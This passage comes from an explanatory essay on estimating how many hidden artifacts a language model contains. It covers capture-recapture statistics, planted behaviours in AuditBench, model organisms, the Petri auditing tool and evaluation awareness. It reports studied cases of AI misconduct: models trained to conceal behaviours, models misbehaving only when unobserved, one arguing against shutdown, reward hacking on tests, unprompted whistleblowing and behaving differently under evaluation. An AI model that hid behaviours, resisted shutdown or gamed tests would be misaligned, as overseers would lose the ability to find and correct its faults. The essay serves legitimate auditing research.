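Two auditors who search a model for artifacts can do the same, with *m* as the number they both find. The method requires every artifact to be equally easy to find, however, and artifacts differ enormously in this respect. Suppose a model has 10 easy artifacts, which each auditor finds with probability 0.9, and 90 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.05. If the auditors work independently, the average results are:

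| | Easy artifacts (10) | Hard artifacts (90) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by each auditor | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Found by both | 8.1 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| Found by at least one | 9.9 | 8.8 | 18.7 |

The estimate is 13.5 × 13.5 / 8.3, or about 22. The auditors would conclude that they had missed about three artifacts, when they had missed 81. This conclusion would look sound because each auditor found more than 60% of what the other found, but nearly all of that overlap comes from the easy artifacts.

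The 22 is still a valid lower bound. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) reviews a version of the bound for repeated searches. With *k* searches, this version multiplies *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) by (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ now count the artifacts that exactly one or exactly two searches found. When two auditors find the same number of artifacts, the resulting bound on the total equals *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

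More auditors would help a great deal in this example. Ten would find about 46 artifacts, including 28 found by only one auditor and seven found by exactly two. The bound would then be about 100, the true number, because the easy artifacts would no longer be among those found by only one or two auditors, and the hard ones happen to be equally hard to find. If the model also had 500 artifacts that each auditor finds with a probability of one in 10,000, the bound would rise only to about 102, although the model would have 600 artifacts.

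The estimate will also be too low if auditors tend to miss the same things. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents' actions that were missing from logs, where the true count was known. Two of the logs passed through software relays that failed at the same time. With only those logs, the 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low, out of 316 to 353. When Theodoro added a different kind of record, the final state of the system, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (or 269 of 300 if the runs set aside for technical faults count as failures). Two AI auditors built on the same model could similarly miss the same things, so it might be better to pair an auditor that reads conversations with one that inspects training data.

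Auditors who divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one checks tone and another checks code, they will rarely find the same artifact, and the small overlap inflates the estimated total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this problem in two automatic searches for citations in mathematical texts, one by label and one by name. Authors need to cite a result in only one of these ways, so just 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name.

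### Different totals from the same data

Analysts can't, in general, solve the problem of unequal detectability by estimating how detectability varies. The ecologist William Link showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes, so analysts can't tell which model is right even with very large samples.

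*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), a follow-up, gives numerical examples. In one, researchers search five times and see 100 different animals. Link does the calculation once assuming that detection chances follow a beta distribution, and once assuming that they follow a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve.

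| Assumption | Seen once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

The observable numbers are almost the same, but the number of unseen animals nearly doubles. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* with a criterion for when data determine the total within a chosen family of distributions. Link had already accepted that this is possible within some families. But researchers seldom have grounds for choosing one family over another, and they have even less experience to guide that choice for model artifacts than for animals.

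Lower bounds remain valid because they hold for every distribution of detection chances. In Link's example, Chao's bound gives at least 25 unseen animals, which is true whether the real number is 83 or 156. There is no corresponding upper bound, since a population could contain any number of additional, almost undetectable animals without the data looking any different. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that, as the sample grows, one common type of estimate that doesn't assume a particular distribution approaches the highest lower bound the data can support rather than the true total.

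Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, recommend estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of appearing in at least one search exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the right answer for the two auditors is 10, because only the easy artifacts meet it. Each easy artifact has a 99% chance of being found by at least one auditor, while each hard one has a chance of about 10%. An audit could report this number along with the threshold, so that readers don't mistake it for a count of every artifact in the model.

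### Code inspection and fuzz testing

Software engineers have used the overlap method since at least 1992, when Stephen Eick and others treated the faults each inspector found as a separate catch. Geer describes a 1993 study by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta of design reviews at Bell Labs. They couldn't control how hard real faults were to find, so they used simulations to test how differences in difficulty and differences between reviewers affected the estimates. They recommended grouping faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group, as long as every group included some faults that more than one reviewer had found.

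In the example with two auditors, following this advice with average counts gives the correct totals of 9 × 9 / 8.1 = 10 easy artifacts and 4.5 × 4.5 / 0.225 = 90 hard ones. But about 80% of the time the auditors would have no hard artifact in common, and the calculation for the hard group would be impossible because it would require dividing by zero. Someone would also have to decide which artifacts were hard without relying on who had found them.

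Geer wanted to use the method to answer the security expert Bruce Schneier's question of whether security holes are sparse or dense. Fixing one hole is real progress if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has 6,000. Geer suggested hiring at least three independent teams to attack the same software. He knew of nobody who had used the method to count undiscovered holes.

These statistics suit fuzz testing better. A fuzzer runs a program on a great many machine-generated inputs to see which make it fail. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas credit Marcel Böhme with treating this as species discovery, using *f*₁/*n* to limit the risk that a fuzzing campaign has missed a bug and to decide when to stop. A fuzzer can supply far more observations than human inspectors, and it records all of them. The result applies only to the fuzzer's own inputs, though, so a bug it triggers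 once in a billion tries might still affect every user who opens a certain menu.

The same limitation applies when developers test a language model with machine-generated prompts, because the missing mass they estimate is for the generator's prompts and not the public's. Many of these generators also build on prompts that have already worked, so their draws aren't independent and the simple formula no longer applies.

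### Applications to language models

The closest precedent for language models concerns their knowledge. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models to list mathematical theorems (30,000 requests for 20 each) and human diseases (3,000 requests for 50 each). They discarded answers they couldn't match to reference works, merged different names for the same item, counted how often each item appeared and applied Efron and Thisted's estimator. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems and had an estimated total of 1,189. The older ChatGPT-3.5 named more, 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064, so the estimates reversed the two models' ranking.

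There are good reasons to distrust the totals. Li and colleagues set *t* to 100, which means forecasting what a hundred times as many answers would contain. The natural logarithm of their 600,000 theorem answers is only about 13, so this is well outside the range where Orlitsky and colleagues' guarantee is useful. The published results also contain contradictions. Each wider category below includes the whole of the narrower one, but has a smaller estimated total:

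| Model | Narrower category | Wider category |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Theorems: 241 | All mathematical concepts: 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Theorems: 515 | All mathematical concepts: 478 |
| Mistral 7B | Anatomical diseases: 1,723 | All human diseases: 1,276 |

These errors arose even with hundreds of thousands of answers and with reference works to define what counts as one item, which are much better conditions than any list of artifacts could provide.

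Nobody seems to have published this kind of estimate for the number of unintended behaviours in a language model. Theodoro cites two related projects from 2026. Daishiro Hirashima used the overlap method to judge how complete security audits by language models were, but the faults were in web applications. Parit Kansal applied it to AI judges looking for mislabelled data, and got intervals that were valid but too wide to improve on a plain count. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to situations rather than failures. It measures how much of a machine-learning system's use will fall in conditions with too little data.

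Studies of model failures usually list categories without the counts that these formulas need. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares three such lists, each with 8 to 20 categories, even though one draws on about 300,000 failures. It points out that each total comes from a single sample size, so it doesn't show how the number of categories grew as the sample did. It proposes drawing repeated subsamples of failures and plotting the number of categories against the sample size.

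*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains a plot of this kind, based on 3,211 failed attempts at tasks by groups of AI agents. The researchers sorted the failures into 26 detailed types. On average, random samples of 50 failures contained 80.8% of the types, samples of 500 contained 95.4% and samples of 2,000 contained 99.2%. Sycophancy was among the last to appear. The curve has to reach 100% at the full sample, because the 26 types are the ones the researchers found there. It therefore shows how many of these types a smaller study would have missed, but doesn't show how many other types the full study missed.

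### Kinds, copies and new releases

The formulas require a rule for when two reports describe the same kind, because different groupings of the same reports can give very different estimates. In the example with 200 reports, suppose a second reviewer decides that six of the twelve single reports are really three pairs. Then *f*₁ is 6, *f*₂ is 9 and *S* is 27, so the missing mass falls to 3% and the Chao1 lower bound to 29. A third reviewer, working from the original list, splits each of the six kinds with two reports into two kinds. Then *f*₁ is 24 and *f*₂ is zero, and the version of Chao1 for that case, *S* + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, gives a lower bound of 312.

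Automatic sorting doesn't remove the problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups items by the words they share, and acknowledges that this leaves paraphrases separate and inflates *f*₁. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) reports that one category of reasoning failure was the most common in all 12 models it tested, but argues that this result is mostly due to the classifier. False reports also inflate *f*₁. Two people rarely make the same mistake, so each misreading tends to be listed as a new kind with a single report.

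Reports also have to be independent, but users copy each other. Suppose that six of the twelve artifacts with one report each get a second report from a user copying the first. There are now 206 reports, *f*₁ is 6 and *f*₂ is 12. The estimated missing mass has fallen from 6% to 3% and the Chao1 bound from 42 to 31.5, though nobody has found a new artifact. A widely shared joke about goblins adds many reports of one kind and makes the list look more complete than it is.

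Eriksson's partial remedy is to treat a whole group of linked observations as one catch. For artifacts, each forum thread would count as a single draw containing a set of kinds, with repeats inside the thread ignored. Good and Toulmin's formula still works if the number of kinds one thread can contain is limited and the threads are independent of each other, but press coverage makes their independence doubtful. Eriksson also describes a case where prediction is hopeless because all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. OpenAI's discovery of the other creature words was a little like this, since the words turned up together.

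Public disclosures by developers are even less suitable. If a company publishes each problem once, every kind on its list has one report, so *f*₁/*n* is 100% for any model. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas exclude curated lists for this reason.

Finally, the population has to stay the same during the search, but chat models change every few months or sooner. If a developer fixes an artifact after the first report, nobody can report it again, and it looks rare even if it was common. Pooling reports from several versions therefore inflates *f*₁, while analyzing each version separately leaves few reports per version.

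Geer describes a method for populations that shrink as their members are caught. If each round removes the same share of what remains, and two rounds remove *n*₁ and *n*₂, the starting number is *n*₁²/(*n*₁ − *n*₂). Catches of 78 and then 57 frogs imply that the pond started with about 290. This method also assumes that everything is equally easy to catch. In the earlier example of repair, users noticed about ten of a model's 100 kinds in the first round and two in the second, so the formula gives a starting total of about 12, not 100. For a better estimate, investigators need to know how likely they are to find a subtle artifact, which they can measure by planting some.

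## Measuring detection rates with planted behaviours

In 1970, the programmer Gerald Weinberg described planting bugs in a program to find out how many real ones its testers were missing. He took the idea from the air-defence system SAGE, which showed radar operators occasional fake aircraft to keep them alert. Because SAGE generated the fakes itself, it could also measure how many each operator missed. Software engineers began planting bugs in the 1970s, and Harlan Mills of IBM used the method to estimate how many real bugs remained in a program.

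The same calculation works for training artifacts. Suppose researchers plant *M* behaviours in a model and a search finds *m* of them. The search's recall, the share it finds, is *R* = *m*/*M*. If the search also finds *n* artifacts that nobody planted, then

total natural artifacts ≈ *n* / *R*

If auditors find 8 of 20 planted behaviours, their recall is 40%. If they also find 6 natural artifacts, they would estimate from that recall that the model has 15, of which 9 are still hidden.

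Dividing the number of finds by *R* gives about the right total whenever the planted behaviours are as easy to find *on average* as the natural artifacts, even if some artifacts are easier to find than others. If a search finds natural artifact *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of finds is the sum of these probabilities, which equals the number of artifacts times their average detection probability. In the earlier example with 10 easy and 90 hard artifacts, the overlap between two auditors gave an estimate of 22. Each auditor found 13.5 artifacts on average, so dividing by the true recall of 13.5% would have given the correct total of 100.

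The difficulty is in planting behaviours with the right average. Weinberg himself conceded that realistic bugs are harder to fake than realistic aircraft.

### The AuditBench experiment

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, agreeing with them when they are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and withholding information that a user might use to harm animals.

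The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some versions on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described evaluators observing it in a fictional model called PRISM-4. During the tests, the system prompt identified every version as PRISM-4. Many versions admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to disclose it, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

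Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model as an investigator agent, an AI model that questions another model to find its hidden behaviours. The agent could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A second AI model, which was given the planted behaviour, counted the run as a success if any guess described it. The agent audited each model 16 times in each of the 13 configurations, for 896 runs per configuration.

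| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user-turn sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user-turn sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent supplies the opening words of the model's reply. The helper is another AI model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without the helper, these three tools did no better than ordinary chat, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. The agent often didn't use them. For example, it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

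Honesty steering adjusts a model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers. It made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. So a recall figure describes how well a particular auditor does with a particular tool.

Recall also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. When they used documents and the weaker secrecy training, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs. When they used conversations and the stronger secrecy training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

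### Differences between behaviours

Each behaviour was present in four models, so the agent had 64 chances to find it with each tool. With ordinary chat, it found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 runs and deference to users in 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model, it found the animal-welfare behaviour less often (37 runs) and deference more often (41 runs). Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and missed things they would otherwise have found.

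A well-matched tool sometimes helped a great deal. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, because an auditor would have to think of posing as an Anthropic researcher. In user-turn sampling, the model itself wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

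Searches with opposite strengths overlap too little, as do auditors who divide up the work, so the two-list estimate is too high. With the AuditBench figures, the error would be slight. Suppose a model has 20 artifacts, ten as easy to find as the animal-welfare behaviour and ten as easy as deference. If the searches are independent, ordinary chat finds 12.0 on average, the agent with Petri transcripts finds 12.2, and both find 7.1. The overlap formula then gives an estimate of 20.6.

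The estimate is much too high when the searches are more sharply opposed. If one search finds 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse, each finds ten artifacts, but only 1.8 on average are on both lists, and the estimate is 56 instead of 20. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the AuditBench example also included ten artifacts that each search had only a 5% chance of finding, the estimate would rise from about 21 to 22, although the true number would be 30. Real audits probably involve both problems, and the overlap alone doesn't show which is larger.

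Opposite strengths are still useful for finding things. In the example with 20 artifacts, the two AuditBench searches together would find about 17.

### Correcting a count of five

Suppose an audit of an ordinary model finds five natural artifacts. Dividing by different recall figures from AuditBench gives very different totals:

| Recall figure | Recall | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, easiest class of models | 86.6% | 6 |
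| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 9 |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 14 |
| Honesty steering, all models | 22.3% | 22 |

Auditors know which tool they used, so they can rule out some of these rows. They are much less able to tell which of the planted models the audited model resembles. For the best tool, the total is 6 or 9 depending on which planted model is the right comparison, and it would be higher still if the audited model's natural artifacts resembled the hardest class.

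Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if every natural artifact has exactly a 35.5% probability of being found in ordinary chat, five finds are consistent with any total from 7 to 29, at 95% confidence. The recall figure is also uncertain, because the 896 runs sample only 14 behaviours, and recall clearly varies widely between them. If the standard deviation between behaviours is 30 percentage points (an invented figure), the average over 14 behaviours has a standard error of 8 points. Recall for behaviours in general could then be anywhere from about 20% to 51%, which would put the estimated total between 25 and 10, before allowing for chance in the five finds.

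Auditors can improve the estimate if they know roughly how hard each artifact they found was to detect. They can then count an artifact that a search finds with probability *p* as 1/*p* artifacts. If four of the five artifacts are as easy to find through ordinary chat as the animal-welfare behaviour, and the fifth is as hard to find as deference, the estimated total is 4 × 64/60 + 64/17, or about 8 instead of 14.

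These calculations cannot account for artifacts that a search has no chance of finding. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes five small models trained to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. One left out obvious safety warnings, and another argued against being shut down. The researchers tried ten methods of getting the models to reveal these behaviours, such as supplying the first words of a confession. The models revealed no more than matched models without the behaviours did. A natural artifact with an equally narrow trigger would add nothing to the count of finds, so dividing that count by recall would still leave it out of the estimate.

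### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The correction works only if recall on natural artifacts is similar to recall on planted behaviours. There are reasons to expect natural artifacts to be harder to find, and a few to expect them to be easier.

AuditBench told its agent that researchers had planted a specific behaviour and that it should keep searching. It also described the target as a pattern that would matter in deployment, and excluded faults such as garbled text and formatting errors. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or what kind of behaviour to look for. The instructions also steered the agent away from many of the artifacts that ordinary training produces, so the 35.5% is at best a recall figure for worrying behaviours.

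Planted behaviours also tend to be strong. A behaviour that appears in half of all relevant responses is almost certain to appear at least once in a sample of ten, while one that appears in 1% of them has only about a 10% chance.

Not all of AuditBench's behaviours were strong, however. The researchers also planted them in a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, and Kane and colleagues checked 13 of those versions before using them. To pass, a version had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Seven passed, and the six that failed included flattery, deference, self-promotion and the preference for Russia's interests. Recall therefore depends on which behaviours count as present. An auditor who finds five of the 13 has a recall of 38% if all 13 count, but 71% if only the seven that passed count and all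 five finds are among them. AuditBench's main results come from the Llama versions, which Kane and colleagues did not check. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all of these showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether recall carries over. A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour. The researchers planted three behaviours in small open models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each behaviour in several ways, then tested how easily various tools could find it. They adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often, however it had been planted.

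Detection rates still varied widely. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. The researchers also planted behaviours by altering part of the data in a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural artifact arises. Those versions were usually among the hardest to read, with an average of 10.8%.

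These percentages come from one tool that reads a model's internals, tested on models with only about a billion parameters, so they can't replace AuditBench's recall figures. But the drop from 41.1% to 16.3% suggests how large the error could be. If recall in an ordinary chat audit fell in the same proportion, from 35.5% to about 14%, finding five natural artifacts would imply a total of about 35 instead of 14.

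Sheshadri and colleagues mention that such a gap could arise because narrow training changes a small, easily read part of a model's internals. Artifacts from ordinary training may be more diffuse.

On the other hand, AuditBench's secrecy training made its behaviours harder to find, and most natural artifacts have no such protection. Nobody trained ChatGPT to conceal its goblins, for example. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models built to make a problem as hard as possible, models that show how a failure could plausibly emerge in realistic training, and models in which researchers deliberately install a behaviour to study it. AuditBench's models are mainly the third type, though their secrecy training makes them partly the first. The correction requires models of the second type, in which the behaviour emerged as it would in realistic training.

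In software testing, *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* (2005) compared real faults with hand-planted faults and with faults that a program generated by making small changes to code. The generated faults resembled the real ones, while the hand-planted ones seemed harder to detect. If that were also true of AI models, recall on planted behaviours would be too low and the corrected totals too high.

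A more direct test is whether a method that works on planted behaviours also finds natural ones already discovered by other means. Kane and colleagues ran this test with a method that further trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form picks it up more readily. The method distinguished the original Qwen from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the check.

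Kane and colleagues then tried the method on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code when it hadn't, but no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When they let only 5% of the trainable parameters change, the model reached 64% of the fully trained level for fabricated code runs and 0% for the other two behaviours. The method also detected a tendency in Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress in long conversations. These successes are encouraging, but people had already found both behaviours, and auditors have to suspect a behaviour before they can use the method to test for it.

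### The dispute over damaged test models

In 2026, researchers also argued over whether planting a behaviour damages the rest of the model. If it does, an auditor may be detecting the damage rather than the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, reports tests of AuditBench's Qwen models and two other sets of altered models. Most did well on a standard knowledge test, but none stayed close to its original model across all the tests. Many followed instructions less well, and almost all became less consistent in their preferences. The Qwen model trained to defer to users reasoned in the proper format before answering only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for the original.

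The most important finding for recall is that the models leaked their training data. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen models trained on documents, without telling them that they were PRISM-4. The models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of the completions anyway. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as an established fact. Multiplying the three shares gives about 3%, so an auditor who read 100 completions would expect about three to describe the hidden behaviour unprompted.

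One of the AuditBench researchers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new chat format, which probably explained the broken reasoning. The researcher added that all the core results came from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. For example, the drop on the knowledge test was small, and a model trained to be poetic or flattering can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. But this commenter agreed that the planted behaviours were more prominent than they should be for testing audits.

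A third reply came from a small group of independent researchers who had built a tool to exploit the leaks. The tool generates many completions and picks out those to which the altered model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They reported that an auditor with this tool detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far. They regard this as a weakness of the benchmark, because a future model that was hiding something wouldn't leak in this way.

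The first reply largely deals with the broken reasoning, since the published recall figures don't depend on the Qwen models, but it doesn't deal with the leaks. AuditBench's best results came from text completion on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues link that success to the format of the training. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) also gave the Llama models everyday requests and found that those with the stronger secrecy training often showed their behaviours where they didn't belong. When asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant's prices, the animal-welfare model added a remark about where restaurants get their ingredients. The 86.6% therefore looks like a poor guide to how often the same tool would find a natural artifact.

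AuditBench also contained an unintended training artifact. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI model to scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, the audited model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for the stronger secrecy training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for this fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests, which suggests less damage than Arcadia Alignment found in other models.

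### The missing count of false alarms

The correction for recall assumes that all the finds are real. If auditors report *G* artifacts and a share *q* of them are genuine, the estimate becomes

total natural artifacts ≈ *Gq* / *R*

With five reports and a recall of 35.5%, the total is 14 if all five are genuine but only about 6 if two are.

AuditBench provides *R* but not *q*, because it doesn't penalise wrong guesses. Each run allowed ten guesses, so the 896 runs with ordinary chat could have produced 8,960, and only about 318 had to be right for the 35.5% success rate. Allowing ten guesses makes sense for comparing tools, since a tool that puts the right answer among ten candidates has helped the auditor. But an auditor of an ordinary model has no answer key and would have to decide which of the ten to believe.

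Prasanna and colleagues provide some evidence on how often an auditor raises a false alarm. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 50 answers from the original Llama, which had no planted behaviour, and asked it to describe the model's hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It correctly concluded that there was none in 49% of trials under one system prompt, 53% under another, and 8% under a third, which told the model not to deny having a goal. In most of the false alarms under the third prompt, the auditor reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up when pressed.

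Some of the guesses that AuditBench counts as wrong may describe real artifacts. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the habits that Llama already had, and an agent that correctly identified one of them would get no credit. All 56 models started from the same Llama, so a natural artifact of Llama should appear among the guesses for many of them, whatever their planted behaviour. A false guess that the agent tends to make about every model would also recur, but it should appear in audits of unrelated models too.

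The scan that found the invented user messages also flagged other behaviours that nobody had planted. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 more responses, and each appeared less than 1% of the time. They concluded that these might be rare sampling accidents rather than side effects of training. However, a subtle artifact could also appear in less than 1% of responses. Distinguishing such an artifact from a sampling accident would take many more responses from both the altered model and the original.

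## Searching conversations with AI auditors

Confirming an artifact that appears in fewer than 1% of responses can take thousands of conversations, more than most people are willing to read. Developers and researchers now give much of this work to AI models. Some AI auditors talk to the model while posing as users, so they find only the artifacts that their invented situations provoke. Others read existing conversations and must recognise any problems in them.

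### How Petri works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses three AI models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. A researcher gives Petri a seed, a short description of a situation to try. In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user who doesn't realise they are near the start of a manic episode, and tries to get the target to support destructive plans.

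The auditor writes a system prompt for the target, invents any tools the scenario needs and sends a first message. Here it might ask for help planning a trip to Nevada after emptying a savings account. When the target calls a tool, no real code runs, so the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to the start, leave out the savings and ask about a spontaneous road trip. The abandoned attempt stays in the auditor's context but is removed from the target's. Finally, the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists the current defaults as 38 such scales and at most 30 turns per conversation.

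Petri can find artifacts that nobody planted. When Anthropic ran the first version's 111 seeds on 14 models, several models tried to expose wrongdoing on their own initiative. In follow-up tests with models working as agents in fictional companies, they sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models were following familiar storylines more than trying to prevent harm.

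Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a January update that brought the number of seeds to 181. The update also added a filter: another AI model checks the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that version 3.0 followed in May, when Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic did this because it wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral. The new version lets users modify the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real coding tool, and a companion tool called Bloom writes seeds from a description of a behaviour.

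What Petri finds depends on which scenarios and behaviours its users think to test. A seed instruction about mania won't reveal a habit that appears in answers about spreadsheets, and criteria for judging deception give no reason to penalise a mention of a goblin. Bloom generates the scenarios, but a user still has to specify the behaviour to test for.

The audits are also small. For version 2.0, Anthropic ran each seed with two different auditors, which gave 362 conversations per model. At 30 turns each, that is fewer than 11,000 replies, so an artifact that occurs in one reply in 10,000 would appear about once. The scores also cannot be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. Anthropic warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

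### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can make an audit miss faults that appear in ordinary use. Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but counting these remarks gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

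Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models recognize tests without saying so. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes prompts mentioning an AI evaluator from prompts mentioning a real user, then used it to tell benchmark questions from real users' messages. At each model's best layer, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, three times each, a judge found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The questions that scored as most test-like were hardly more likely to produce answers that showed awareness. Benchmark questions also differ from real messages in subject and style, so the pattern may partly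 reflect those differences.

Another approach is to measure how easily a model can tell an audit from a real conversation. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real conversation, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the audit, which would be 50% if it couldn't tell them apart.

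Their audits tested for reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which no correct code could pass. The realism win rate averaged 4.6% over 50 audits with standard Petri. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, but Sonnet 4.5's hacking rate didn't change significantly. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a slightly higher hacking rate in the realistic audits, though the margin of error was wide.

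This is only weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter. At 32.8%, the judge still identified the audit in two-thirds of the pairs. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

Real materials helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the added materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The judge also treated genuine conversations as suspicious when they contained harmful requests. In ordinary chat, giving the auditor examples of real users' messages did little to make its sycophancy tests more realistic. This matters because many subtle artifacts would appear in ordinary chat.

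The most direct way to see whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is to tell the model about the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this with a task that measures how far a model's own values bias its answers. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. An audit could therefore underestimate even a subtle bias, although a model that only suspects a test may not react like one that has been told.

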